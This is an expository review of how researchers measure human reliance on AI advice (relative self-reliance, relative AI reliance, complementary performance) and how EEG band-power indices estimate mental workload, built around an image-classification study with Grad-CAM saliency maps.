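# Neural measures of explanation comprehension and overreliance on AI advice

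## AI advice, reliance and brain recording

AI systems recommend diagnoses to doctors, bail decisions to judges and loan decisions to bank staff, and a person usually makes the final decision. In research on these settings, AI advice means any answer or recommendation from an AI system that a person may accept or reject. People sometimes accept advice that is wrong. To prevent this, designers often show an explanation of why the system gave the advice. Researchers disagree about how much explanations help, and they usually rely on people's answers and questionnaire ratings, which don't establish what people were thinking. Some researchers have therefore recorded brain activity during the task, often with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

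### A single trial

In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024), participants sat half a metre from a monitor, wearing a cap with 32 electrodes, and identified objects in photographs. Each trial began with a beep and a cross shown for 0.3 seconds. Participants then saw a photograph with so much visual noise that it could be hard to tell a cat from a bottle. They had six seconds to choose one of four answers with an arrow key, and then rated their confidence. The same picture then reappeared with one answer highlighted next to an "AI" icon, and participants could keep or change their choice. The AI's answer was right for 80% of the pictures.

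In half of the experiment, the only help is the highlighted answer. In the other half, a saliency map also colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues made their maps with Grad-CAM, a widely used algorithm. An image-recognition network turns a picture into many "feature maps", each of which marks where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a given answer depends on each feature map, weights the maps accordingly, adds them up and overlays the sum on the picture as a heat map. The heat map shows which parts of the picture influenced the answer, but not how the network interpreted them. If the model mistakes a dog for a cat, for example, the colour may still fall on the animal.

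How hard the participant worked, whether they followed the advice when they should have, and whether they understood the explanation each need their own evidence, and this trial provides it only for the first two. Zhang and colleagues used the EEG to estimate mental workload, which is how much of a person's limited cognitive resources a task is using. Comparing the participant's two answers with the true label shows whether they followed the advice when they should have. Understanding the explanation means grasping it well enough to use it, for instance to predict or check the AI's answers. The participant is not asked what the colours mean, and the EEG used in the main analysis came from the first viewing, before either the advice or the map had appeared.

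Mental effort, comprehension of an explanation and a correct final answer can easily occur without one another. Someone may study a picture hard, fail to understand the map and still answer correctly because the AI was right. Someone else may see exactly which region the map highlights, find it convincing and abandon a correct answer.

### Why participants answer twice

The two-stage design, in which people answer a question, receive advice and then answer again, comes from older research on human advisers. In that research's judge-advisor framework, a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it. Studies with an AI as the adviser became much more common around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and the two-stage design has since become close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026)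 reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* why the first answer is needed. Suppose an AI wrongly calls a mole benign and the doctor's final verdict is also benign. The advice may have drawn the doctor away from a correct opinion, or the doctor may have made the same mistake unaided. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if the doctor also gave an answer before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues consider the difference important ethically as well as statistically.

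Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to study advice that arrives with the task, because many real decisions include no independent first step and because people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. Zhang and colleagues note that answering first, as in their own procedure, is known to reduce the acceptance of wrong advice. Two-stage experiments therefore probably understate how often people would take wrong advice at work.

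Separating the two answers in time is one way to weaken anchoring on the first. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images without advice, then classify the same material with advice in a second session. In the laboratory version, the sessions were at least a day apart. But people's judgements of difficult images vary from day to day even without advice, so a new guess that happens to match the AI's answer will look like a switch caused by the advice.

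Most of these studies use systems that output a single label, which a person can only accept or reject. A chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs, some right and some wrong, and a user can accept only part of it. To apply the measures below to such replies, researchers would first have to decide what counts as one piece of advice.

### Counting good and bad reliance

When a decision has two options, the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because it is then impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. In the other four, the person either keeps their first answer or switches to the AI's. Switching from a right answer to wrong advice is overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice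 is underreliance.

Schemmer and colleagues defined two ratios that summarise how someone handles disagreements, using an idea from the preprint *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022).

- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the number of cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the first answer, divided by all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong.
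- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the number of cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the advice, divided by all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right.

RSR and RAIR both range from 0 to 1. A low RSR means a lot of overreliance, and a low RAIR means a lot of underreliance. Schemmer and colleagues treat a score of 1 on both as a theoretical ideal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

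In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree 100 times. In 20 of these cases the person is initially right and the AI is wrong. The person keeps their answer in 12 of them, so RSR is 12/20 = 0.60. In the other 80 cases the person is initially wrong and the AI is right. The person switches in 56 of them, so RAIR is 56/80 = 0.70. The person overrelies 8 times and underrelies 24 times, and 68 of the 100 final answers are right.

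An experimenter who recorded only how often the person switched to the AI's answer would count 8 + 56 = 64 switches in the 100 disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists this measure as the switch fraction, alongside the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Two other people could have the same switch fraction of 0.64 but different RSR and RAIR scores. One could give up 16 of the 20 right answers and correct 48 of the 80 wrong ones, for an RSR of 0.20, a RAIR of 0.60 and 52 right answers at the end. The other could keep all 20 right answers and correct 64 of the wrong ones, for an RSR of 1.00, a RAIR of 0.80 and 84 right answers.

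The same problem arises when people receive the advice together with the task. Schoeffer and colleagues consider ten two-option decisions with an AI that is right on seven. A person who follows the AI seven times out of ten can score 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which seven pieces of advice they follow. Someone who follows seven but cannot tell good advice from bad would average 58%, below the 70% the AI scores alone.

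In real data, the gap between agreement and reliance can be large. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 skin lesions each as benign or malignant, before and after seeing advice. The researchers deliberately made the advice wrong for 5 of the 24 lesions. Their counts cover all eight combinations.

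| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | kept own right answer | 487 |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | 82 |
| wrong | right | right | switched to right advice | 139 |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | 1,245 |
| right | right | right | AI confirmed a right answer | 2,847 |
| right | right | wrong | abandoned a shared right answer | 6 |
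| wrong | wrong | wrong | AI confirmed a wrong answer | 543 |
| wrong | wrong | right | corrected a shared error | 3 |

RSR comes to 487/569, or 85.6%, and RAIR to 139/1,384, or 10.0%. These doctors resisted bad advice well, but they resisted good advice slightly more often, holding on to a wrong first answer in 90% of the cases in which the AI could have corrected it. Their final answers nonetheless fell on the same side as the AI's, both right or both wrong, in 67% of the 5,352 cases, which sounds like heavy reliance. When doctor and AI started out apart, the doctor came round to the AI's side only 11% of the time; nearly all the agreement had been there from the start. (The doctors answered on a sliding scale, and Küper and colleagues scored positions near the middle as wrong, so some "wrong" first answers were closer to undecided.)

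The table also shows that the overreliance rate depends heavily on the denominator. An older convention counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the person thought at first. By that rule, the dermatologists overrelied in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, or 56%. Among the cases in which they were initially right, the rate is 82 in 569, or 14%. Raees and Papangelis found the two conventions equally common, with ten studies each (the remaining two sort cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed). Overreliance rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking their denominators.

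Calculating the switch fraction separately for right and wrong advice removes most of the ambiguity. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, people who had disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 74% of the time when it was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong. Because each image had only two possible labels, these figures give a RAIR of 0.74 and an RSR of 0.65. The participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still gave up about a third of their initially correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong.

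Questionnaires about trust cannot replace such counts, because trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A client who distrusts a bank adviser may still take the advice because it seems the best option available. When trust and reliance are related, trust is linked more to how much people follow advice than to how well they distinguish right advice from wrong. In Peters and Scharlau's study, participants who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38 between trust and the change in performance) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39).

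### Doing better than either alone

On most accounts, the reason to pair a person with an AI is to achieve complementary performance, which means that the two together are more accurate than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues write this condition as P(H&AI) > max(P(H), P(AI)), where P is accuracy, H the person and AI the system. A pair can be more accurate than the unaided person but still less accurate than the AI, in which case, on accuracy alone, it would be better to leave the person out.

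RSR and RAIR determine whether a pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Let m be the number of cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, and n the number in which the AI was right and the person wrong. Assume that people keep an answer that the AI shares, as the dermatologists nearly always did. The pair then beats the person alone when RAIR × n exceeds (1 − RSR) × m, that is, when the person switches to more right answers than wrong ones. It beats the AI alone when RSR × m exceeds (1 − RAIR) × n, that is, when the person rejects more wrong AI answers than right ones.

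In the invented example, m is 20 and n is 80. The person accepts 56 corrections and loses 8 right answers, which is clearly better than working alone. But they overrule only 12 of the AI's errors and reject 24 of its corrections, so the pair gets 68 right answers, compared with 80 for the AI alone. At an RSR of 0.60, this person would need a RAIR above 0.85 to beat the AI. If the person and the AI were equally good, with 50 disagreements going each way, a RAIR above 0.40 would be enough. When the AI is much more accurate, the person has few of its errors to overrule and many chances to reject correct advice. That is why *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an early set of experiments with more than 1,500 participants, used tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

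Most experiments give the same result as the invented example. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, most of them about older kinds of AI. Results vary widely between studies, and the newer analysis covers writing and other creative work as well as advice, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular task. But they are a reason not to assume that adding a human check improves on the AI.

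RSR and RAIR are less exact when people choose among more than two options. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that a person and an AI may settle on an answer that neither had proposed, which these measures do not count. Rejecting a wrong answer also no longer guarantees finding the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical people who sort images into 1,000 classes and can tell perfectly when the AI is right. Both rely on it almost flawlessly by the usual definition, yet one has an expected accuracy of 82% and the other 55%. Zhang and colleagues, whose participants had four options, had to adapt the RSR formula for this reason.

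A deeper objection is to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. If an adviser is right in four out of five disagreements and the person can't tell which advice is wrong, it is sensible to follow the advice every time, and the occasional wrong answer is bad luck. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. In their framework, a person overrelies on the AI if they follow it more often than an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it perfectly.

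Under this definition, the person in the example, who switched 64% of the time, might not be overrelying at all. If the cases offered no clue to which advice was wrong, the ideal rate of switching would be 100%, and the person would be underrelying overall despite the 8 lost answers. Guo and colleagues also separate the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. This distinction is useful because telling people how accurate the AI is might reduce the first kind of loss but would do little about the second. Their approach is harder to apply than RSR and RAIR, which need only a tally, because an experimenter has to estimate the probabilities that determine the ideal decision-maker's choices. The tally also gives a definite label to each single trial, the unit that brain recordings work with, but that label reflects the outcome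 and not the quality of the reasoning.

### What brain recordings pick up

Active nerve cells produce small electrical currents. When many thousands of neighbouring cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are active together, their currents add up to a voltage on the scalp, measured in millionths of a volt. EEG tracks this voltage millisecond by millisecond. It is much less precise about where the activity came from, because the skull smears the signal over several centimetres and many different arrangements of sources would produce the same pattern at the electrodes. An electrode at the front of the head therefore does not necessarily record the tissue beneath it.

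Blinks, jaw movements and tense neck muscles produce larger voltages than the brain does, so Zhang and colleagues asked participants to move as little as possible, gave them a fixed time for each decision and ruled out text-based tasks. The conductive gel put off many women, and only 6 of the 34 participants in the analysis were female.

Researchers read the EEG in two main ways. One is to split a stretch of signal into rhythms of different speeds and measure the strength of each, known as band power. Theta rhythms run at about 4 to 7 cycles per second and tend to grow stronger over the front of the head as a task becomes more demanding. Alpha rhythms run at about 8 to 12 cycles per second and tend to weaken over the parietal region, towards the back of the head. Zhang and colleagues divided frontal theta power by parietal alpha power to get their workload index. This method loses some of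 EEG's precision in time, because one cycle of a slow theta wave lasts a quarter of a second and a stable estimate takes a second or more of signal. Zhang and colleagues used three-second windows, which are too long for band power to show the moment at which someone recognised what the picture showed.

To study brief moments, researchers use the event-related potential (ERP), the average EEG response time-locked to an event, such as the appearance of AI advice. The response to one event is usually too small to see against the ongoing brain activity. Averaging reduces this background because it differs each time, while the response stays roughly the same. Over 100 repetitions, background fluctuations of 10 millionths of a volt shrink to about 1 millionth. The averaged response is a series of peaks and troughs, named for their polarity and their timing or order. The N2 is a negative wave about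 200 to 350 milliseconds after the event, often larger when something conflicts with what the person expected or was about to do. The P3 is a positive wave that starts at about 300 milliseconds and is larger for events that are rare or matter for the task. The N400 is a negative wave that peaks near 400 milliseconds and is larger when a word or picture fits its context badly.

Measuring an ERP requires an event with a sharp onset, repeated dozens of times. A highlighted answer is close to ideal because it appears at a known moment and conveys one thing. A written explanation is much less suitable because people read it over time, and their eyes jump several times a second, with each jump adding its own electrical disturbance. Experimenters usually avoid these problems by flashing sentences one word at a time in the centre of the screen, at an unnatural pace. Some laboratories now combine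 EEG with eye tracking and average the signal around each fixation, which allows more natural reading but requires a way to separate the overlapping responses. A saliency map falls between a highlighted answer and a written explanation, since it appears all at once but people may need seconds to look it over.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is far better at showing where brain activity occurs. Blood flow to active brain tissue supplies more oxygen than the tissue uses. Haemoglobin's magnetic properties change with the oxygen it carries, so a scanner can map the difference in blocks two or three millimetres wide, even deep in the brain. The signal is an indirect and slow measure of neural activity. It peaks about five seconds after an event and takes ten seconds or more to subside, so the responses to a picture, the advice and the final decision overlap unless the experimenter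 spaces them out or varies the gaps. Participants lie on their backs in a loud, narrow tube and answer with buttons, and head movements of a few millimetres can spoil the images. They can read in the scanner, but they cannot switch between documents and type as they would at a desk.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to track the same changes in blood oxygen. A headband or cap shines near-infrared light through the scalp, and detectors about three centimetres away measure how much comes back. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb different wavelengths. The equipment is wearable and works despite moderate movement, so participants can sit at an ordinary computer, read at their own speed and type. However, fNIRS reaches only the outer one or two centimetres of the brain, locates activity only to within two or three centimetres, and also picks up blood flow in the scalp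 that is unrelated to thought. Dark or thick hair blocks the light, which is partly why many studies record only from the forehead. The blood responds no faster than it does in a scanner, so fNIRS is better suited to comparing longer stretches of work, such as several minutes with explanations and several minutes without, than to studying the half-second in which a person decides to take the AI's answer.

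## Mental workload and how EEG estimates it

Zhang and colleagues estimated mental workload from the EEG rather than asking participants after each picture how hard the choice had been, partly because rating difficulty is a second task that can distract from the first. (They did ask for a confidence rating, but left it out of their analysis.) Workload depends on the person as well as the task, so researchers cannot infer it from the task alone. They have no standard way to measure it and do not fully agree on what it is. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) compared 91 studies, whose definitions, tasks and designs differed too much for a formal meta-analysis.

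### Workload and related concepts

Tao and colleagues distinguish workload from task load, which is the amount of work someone has to do. The two usually rise together, but only while the person can cope. Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025) warn in *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* that overloaded people may stop meeting the task's demands, so their workload can be low when task load is highest. An experimenter who labels that condition "high workload" will then mislabel the recording.

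Task complexity, the number of elements and steps in a task, is a property of the task and doesn't depend on who does it. Multiplying 47 by 36 mentally takes the same steps for everyone who follows the school method, but it uses the full mental capacity of most people and very little of the capacity of someone practised at mental arithmetic.

Decision difficulty is how hard a person finds it to choose because several answers seem plausible. Zhang and colleagues varied it while keeping complexity constant, with one picture and four options each time, and used workload as an indicator of it. That is usually reasonable, but a decision can be difficult without a high workload, and workload can be high without a difficult decision. Someone adding up a long column of figures works hard although only one answer is plausible. Someone who can't tell whether a blurred shape is a cat or a dog may just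 guess, which takes little effort even though the decision is difficult. A person who has given up on a picture may also be especially likely to accept the AI's answer.

Effort is what a person deliberately puts in. Workload can be high while effort in this sense is low, as when a fast video game takes up nearly all of a player's attention without the player having to make themselves concentrate. Arousal is the body's general alertness, which can be high even without a task, as in a nervous airline passenger during heavy turbulence. Time pressure depends on how much time people have compared with how much they need. Pressing a key within half a second of a flash involves a tight deadline but very little thought, while a chess player without a clock can be thinking at full capacity. Zhang and colleagues allowed six seconds for every picture, which puts more time pressure on someone who needs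 five seconds than on someone who needs one.

### Computing the workload index

To calculate the workload index, Zhang and colleagues started with 128 voltage readings per second from each electrode. They filtered the signal to keep only fluctuations between 0.1 and 32 cycles per second. This range includes the theta and alpha rhythms but excludes very slow drifts and the hum of mains electricity. They then subtracted the average voltage of all the other electrodes from each electrode's voltage to cancel out anything common to the whole scalp.

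Next, they cut the recording into trials, each running from 0.3 seconds before a picture appeared to 6 seconds after. They subtracted the average voltage in the last 0.2 seconds before the picture from the whole trial, and discarded trials without an answer.

A Fourier transform converts a stretch of voltage into a spectrum, which gives the signal's power at each frequency. Zhang and colleagues calculated spectra for three-second windows, starting a new window every 0.1 seconds. They report 58 windows per trial, but only 31 such windows fit into six seconds. Relative power is the power within a band divided by the total power, so it does not change when a poor electrode contact weakens all frequencies equally. AI4Europe's *Decision Difficulty EEG Dataset*, whose description matches this experiment, may allow others to recompute the index.

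The borders of the frequency bands have to fit the person, because the alpha rhythm peaks at around 10 cycles per second in a typical adult but at 9 in some people and 11 in others. If the lower border of the alpha band is fixed at 8, part of a slow alpha rhythm could be counted as theta. The individual alpha frequency method finds each person's peak and places the bands relative to it.

Finally, they divided relative theta power at Fz by relative alpha power at Pz. Both electrodes sit on the midline of the head, Fz towards the front and Pz towards the back. (Their text describes the inverse ratio, but their equation has theta on top.) Because theta tends to rise with demand and alpha tends to fall, a higher index should mean higher workload. Some invented values show how the ratio behaves.

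| Trial | Theta at Fz | Alpha at Pz | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy picture | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Hard picture, theta up and alpha down | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Hard picture, only alpha down | 0.30 | 0.125 | 2.4 |
| Hard picture, theta and alpha both up | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.5 |

The second and third trials have the same index, although theta did not change in the third. In the fourth, theta and alpha both grew by a fifth, so the index did not change. A reader who sees only the ratio can't tell these cases apart, so researchers who use it should also report theta and alpha separately.

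Dividing by alpha also makes the index unstable in people with little alpha. If theta is 0.30, a 0.01 drop in alpha raises the index from 1.5 to about 1.6 when alpha starts at 0.20, but from 6 to 7.5 when alpha starts at 0.05.

Each trial yields a series of index values, one per window. Zhang and colleagues summarised each series by its root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to large values) and its variance. They used these two numbers to sort each participant's decisions into low and high workload.

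### How well theta and alpha track demand

The main quantitative summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Chikhi and colleagues, *EEG measures of cognitive workload*, which combined 45 effect sizes from 24 studies with 723 participants. It reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between conditions in standard deviations. Higher workload was associated with more theta power (g = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.95), less alpha power (g = −0.25) and more beta power (g = 0.50, 0.21 to 0.79). Beta rhythms are faster than alpha, at about 13 to 30 cycles per second, and the workload index does not include them. The published interval for alpha, −0.45 to 0.04, includes zero, but the abstract calls the effect significant, so the upper limit is probably missing a minus sign.

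Chikhi and colleagues conclude that theta, especially over the front of the head, is the best single indicator. They also found that results varied between studies and that publication bias may have inflated them. Even if the effects are as large as reported, they are modest for judging individual recordings. If theta values under low and high workload formed two bell curves 0.68 standard deviations apart, a random high-workload value would exceed a random low-workload value about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For alpha, the expected difference would appear about 57% of the time.

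Theta again ranked first when Tao and colleagues counted significant results. It was significantly related to workload in 75% of the studies that tested it, compared with 59% for alpha and 58% for beta. These counts don't measure the size of effects, and the reviewed studies had a median of only 16 participants, so many could have missed real effects.

Alpha is the less dependable half of the index because it doesn't always change in the same direction as workload rises. Lu (2025), in *Linking the multiple-demand cognitive control system to human electrophysiological activity*, notes that alpha power rises with demand in some experiments and falls in others. The direction may depend on factors such as whether items appear together or one after another, and whether the material is verbal or visual. In *Correlation Between Physiological and Performance-Based Metrics to Estimate Pilots' Cognitive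 Workload*, theta and alpha power both increased from the easiest to the hardest condition (last row of the table). *Feature Selection Model based on EEG Signals for Assessing the Cognitive Workload*, a study of drivers, found the reverse of the expected pattern, with more theta in the easier task and more alpha in the harder one.

Some direct evidence supports the ratio. Pušica and colleagues cite experiments in which frontal theta divided by parietal alpha correlated with task load, but they add that such spectral measures separate the extremes better than the levels in between. Zhang and colleagues likewise plot values for two participants in whom the index clearly differed between easy and hard pictures, while medium ones were much harder to tell apart. *An Evaluation of the EEG alpha-to-theta and theta-to-alpha band Ratios* (2022) found the ratios useful for distinguishing two levels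 of self-reported workload. However, Pušica and colleagues point out that most of the low ratings in the public recordings behind this line of work came from people who were resting. It is much easier to distinguish rest from work than a hard decision from an easy one.

People's own ratings can't establish whether an EEG estimate of workload is accurate, because the ratings may be wrong too. In *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025), frontal theta and alpha suggested that people reading data visualisations put in more effort than they reported. They may have underestimated their effort, or the EEG may have reflected something else.

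### New tasks, people and days

In *Cross-Task Consistency of Electroencephalography-Based Mental Workload Indicators*, Ke, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested 17 people on two very different tasks. In the N-back task, letters appear one at a time and participants decide whether each matches the letter n places earlier. The easy version used n = 1 and the hard version n = 3. The other task was a multitasking battery that NASA developed to imitate a pilot's work. Participants simultaneously tracked a moving target, monitored a panel of instruments and managed resources. The easy version had 2 instrument events a minute and the hard version had 20.

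In both tasks, theta power rose and alpha power fell as the difficulty increased, but at different places on the scalp. Theta rose over frontal and parietal regions in the N-back task and mainly over central and parietal regions during multitasking. An index that measures theta only at Fz is therefore well suited to the N-back task but could miss much of the change during multitasking. Theta can even change in opposite directions at electrodes a few centimetres apart. In *Multisubject "Learning" for Mental Workload Classification*, it increased with workload at Fz and decreased at Cz, the electrode at the top of the head.

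Task type affected theta and alpha more strongly than difficulty did. At Fz, Ke and colleagues measured more theta and less alpha during multitasking than during the N-back task, in both the easy and hard versions. But participants rated the two easy versions about equally effortful, and the hard N-back task as more effortful than hard multitasking. Someone comparing only the raw EEG values would therefore wrongly conclude that multitasking was more demanding.

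Ke and colleagues also measured event-related potentials to sounds, such as a door knock or a dog's bark, that participants had to ignore during both tasks. These responses mostly shrank under higher workload, at similar sites in both tasks, presumably because a busy brain has less capacity left for irrelevant sounds. They transferred between tasks better than band power did, but only after averaging five or ten of them. The sounds came 8 to 22 seconds apart, so ten take about two and a half minutes, far too long to estimate the workload of a six-second decision.

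Many researchers now train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled recordings to assign new ones to workload levels. They can combine many electrodes and frequencies, so they might find a pattern that a simple ratio misses. Pušica and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of such classifiers. Three of the four reviewers work for an EEG company, mBrainTrain, though their conclusions do not promote the technology.

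In 37% of the studies, researchers split the EEG segments at random into training and test data. Neighbouring seconds of the same recording can then end up in both sets, which inflates the accuracy. Kingphai and Moshfeghi, in *Mental workload assessment using deep learning models from EEG Signals*, make the same criticism and recommend holding out whole sessions for testing. The effect can be large. In an example from Pušica and colleagues' review, a classifier by Fan and others reached 99% accuracy when they trained and tested it on the same people, but 66.8% on new people. Each person provided one resting block and one task block, with a single workload rating for each block, so a classifier that recognised the person could often get the rating right without measuring workload.

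Accuracy also depends on how many workload levels a classifier must distinguish. To compare classifiers, Pušica and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the accuracy and pₑ is the accuracy expected by chance. On the multitasking battery, one classifier was 76% accurate with two levels and another was 66.2% accurate with four. If all levels are equally common, their kappas are 0.52 and 0.55, so the second did slightly better relative to chance. In a simpler memory task, the best classifier reached 98% accuracy with four levels, even on people it had not been trained on.

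Transfer to new tasks is the hardest test for EEG estimates of workload. Baldwin and Penaranda, whose work Pušica and colleagues discuss, used three memory tasks. Their models were 86% to 89% accurate within each task but worse than chance when trained on one task and tested on another. Transfer has worked best when the tasks were similar or when the easy and hard levels differed greatly in difficulty. Lu describes a similar limit in six tasks that involved working memory, switching between rules or ignoring distractions. Theta, alpha and beta power each distinguished hard from easy versions of the same task, but the patterns did not carry over to all the other tasks.

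EEG also varies from day to day in the same person. Chaturvedi and Ahirwal (2026), in *SHAP analysis of an improved EEG-based mental workload classification framework*, used recordings of 15 people in three weekly sessions and classified two-second segments into three workload levels with up to 82.7% accuracy. But in those recordings, each higher level added a new subtask, and the highest included radio messages. Pušica and colleagues warn that with such designs a classifier may be detecting the subtasks instead of the workload. The most informative electrodes lay over the parieto-occipital and temporal regions, which would fit differences in what people saw and heard at least as well as differences in workload. In a 2023 experiment, Ke and others changed only the pace of the subtasks and tested classifiers on new sessions. Accuracy for rest, low and high workload was 59%, and the classifier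 often confused low with high.

Zhang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by sorting each person's trials separately within one task. But they recorded each participant only once, and they acknowledge that they could not check whether their measure was reliable on other days or at other times of day.

### Other causes of a change in the index

The hard pictures in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also looked different from the easy ones. The researchers had classified pictures in advance as easy, medium or hard, based partly on the amount of visual noise and partly on the confidence, speed, accuracy and agreement of online workers who had seen the same pictures. Alpha power towards the back of the head responds to visual input and visual attention, so a noisy picture might lower it even in someone who is not trying to name the object. Comparing equally noisy pictures that a participant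 found easy or hard would help to separate the effects of visual noise and mental workload.

Some of the electrical activity from blinks can fall into the theta range, and it is strongest near the front of the head. To remove it, Zhang and colleagues relied on subtracting the average of the other electrodes, which removes only what all electrodes share. If a blink adds 60 millionths of a volt at Fz, 5 at Pz and an average of 20 at the other electrodes, then after the subtraction Fz is still 40 too high, and Pz, which the blink barely affected, is now 15 too low. Ke and colleagues instead used independent component analysis, which splits the recording into separate sources so that researchers can remove those that look like eye movements. Zhang and colleagues decided against this method because it can give inconsistent results and distort the signal.

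Blink rate also changes with workload. Tao and colleagues found a significant relationship in 71% of the studies that measured it, and people tend to blink less when a task is visually demanding. Blink artifacts left in the EEG could therefore add false theta to easy trials and hide part of a real increase in hard ones.

Muscle activity can lower the index even when the theta rhythm has not changed. A frown, for example, adds fast activity over the forehead, which raises total power at Fz and so reduces relative theta power. Larger movements make workload harder to detect in other ways. In one experiment that Pušica and colleagues describe, participants did the multitasking battery while exercising, and a classifier was right 70.8% of the time for people on a treadmill and 56.7% for people on a stationary bicycle.

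Fatigue can also raise theta, although not in everyone. Zhang and colleagues' 240 trials lasted over an hour, not counting breaks. They varied the order of easy and hard sets between participants, which balances fatigue across the group but not within each person, and they sorted the trials person by person. If someone saw many of the hard pictures late in the session, tiredness and difficulty would both have raised theta. However, fatigue does not necessarily explain workload effects. In *ICA-Derived EEG Correlates to Mental Fatigue, Effort, and Workload*, people directed simulated air traffic with an average of about 38 aircraft in the low-workload periods and 58 in the high-workload periods. Frontal power rose and parietal power fell as the number of aircraft increased, whether or not the researchers first removed gradual changes over the session.

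The last confound is non-rhythmic EEG activity, whose power declines smoothly from slow to fast frequencies. Ordinary band power adds this background to the rhythms. Suppose the background accounts for 0.20 of the 0.30 theta power and 0.08 of the 0.20 alpha power in the easy trial above. If it becomes steeper, so that these parts change to 0.24 and 0.07, the index rises from 1.5 to 0.34/0.19, or about 1.8, with no change in either rhythm. According to Lu, the background tends to become steeper with demand in tasks that involve switching or suppressing responses, and flatter in working-memory tasks, so it could either raise or lower the index.

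Rawls and Sponheim (2025), in *Oscillatory and Aperiodic Contributions to EEG Event‐Related Time‐Frequency Metrics During Cognitive Control*, separated rhythmic from non-rhythmic activity in EEG recordings from US military veterans. In one task, 64 participants indicated the direction of an arrow flanked by arrows pointing the same or the opposite way. When the arrows conflicted, frontal theta rhythms grew stronger and posterior alpha rhythms weaker, so the familiar effects were mainly rhythmic. But non-rhythmic power also differed between the two kinds of trial, and subtracting pre-stimulus activity did not remove its influence. These results are fairly reassuring about theta but less so about alpha, because alpha power still correlated strongly with non-rhythmic power after this correction.

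Lu argues that the non-rhythmic part may be the better measure of demand. In the six-task experiment, its overall power best distinguished hard from easy versions and generalized across tasks better than theta did. If that result holds up, an index that mixes the rhythmic and non-rhythmic parts may sometimes work because of the non-rhythmic part, which researchers usually treat as background.

### Comparisons within one person and one task

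The index is most reliable for comparing many trials by the same person, in the same task and session, with stimuli that look alike. If someone averages 2.4 on one set of such trials and 1.5 on another, and theta and alpha both moved in the expected directions, the first set was probably more demanding. No particular value marks overload, and a radiologist with an index of 2.4 is not necessarily working harder than a colleague with 1.5. A low value could result from expertise, giving up or leaving the work to a tool.

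These limits affect studies of explanations. Suppose an experimenter compares the index with and without a saliency map to find out whether the map makes a decision more demanding. The map covers the picture in colour, so the two conditions differ visually as well as in the thinking they require. A meaningless overlay with similar colours would be a better comparison than the bare picture. Zhang and colleagues also recorded EEG while the advice and maps were on the screen, but left those recordings out of their main analysis.

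## Decision difficulty and overreliance on AI advice

People most want AI advice on hard decisions, such as reading an unclear medical scan. The advice is riskiest on those decisions if people are also worst at spotting errors in it there. To test whether they are, Zhang and colleagues used the workload index to sort each participant's decisions into low and high workload, then compared how the participant handled advice in the two groups.

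### Difficulty, ambiguity and effort

Zhang and colleagues contrast their pictures, which are difficult because several answers seem plausible, with the mazes in an earlier experiment. A larger maze takes more effort, but anyone who traces the route will find out whether it reaches the exit. Looking longer at a noisy photograph may add nothing. People can therefore check a route that the AI has drawn through a maze, even when they are short of time, but someone torn between "cat" and "dog" can only check the AI's answer against the same blurred shape.

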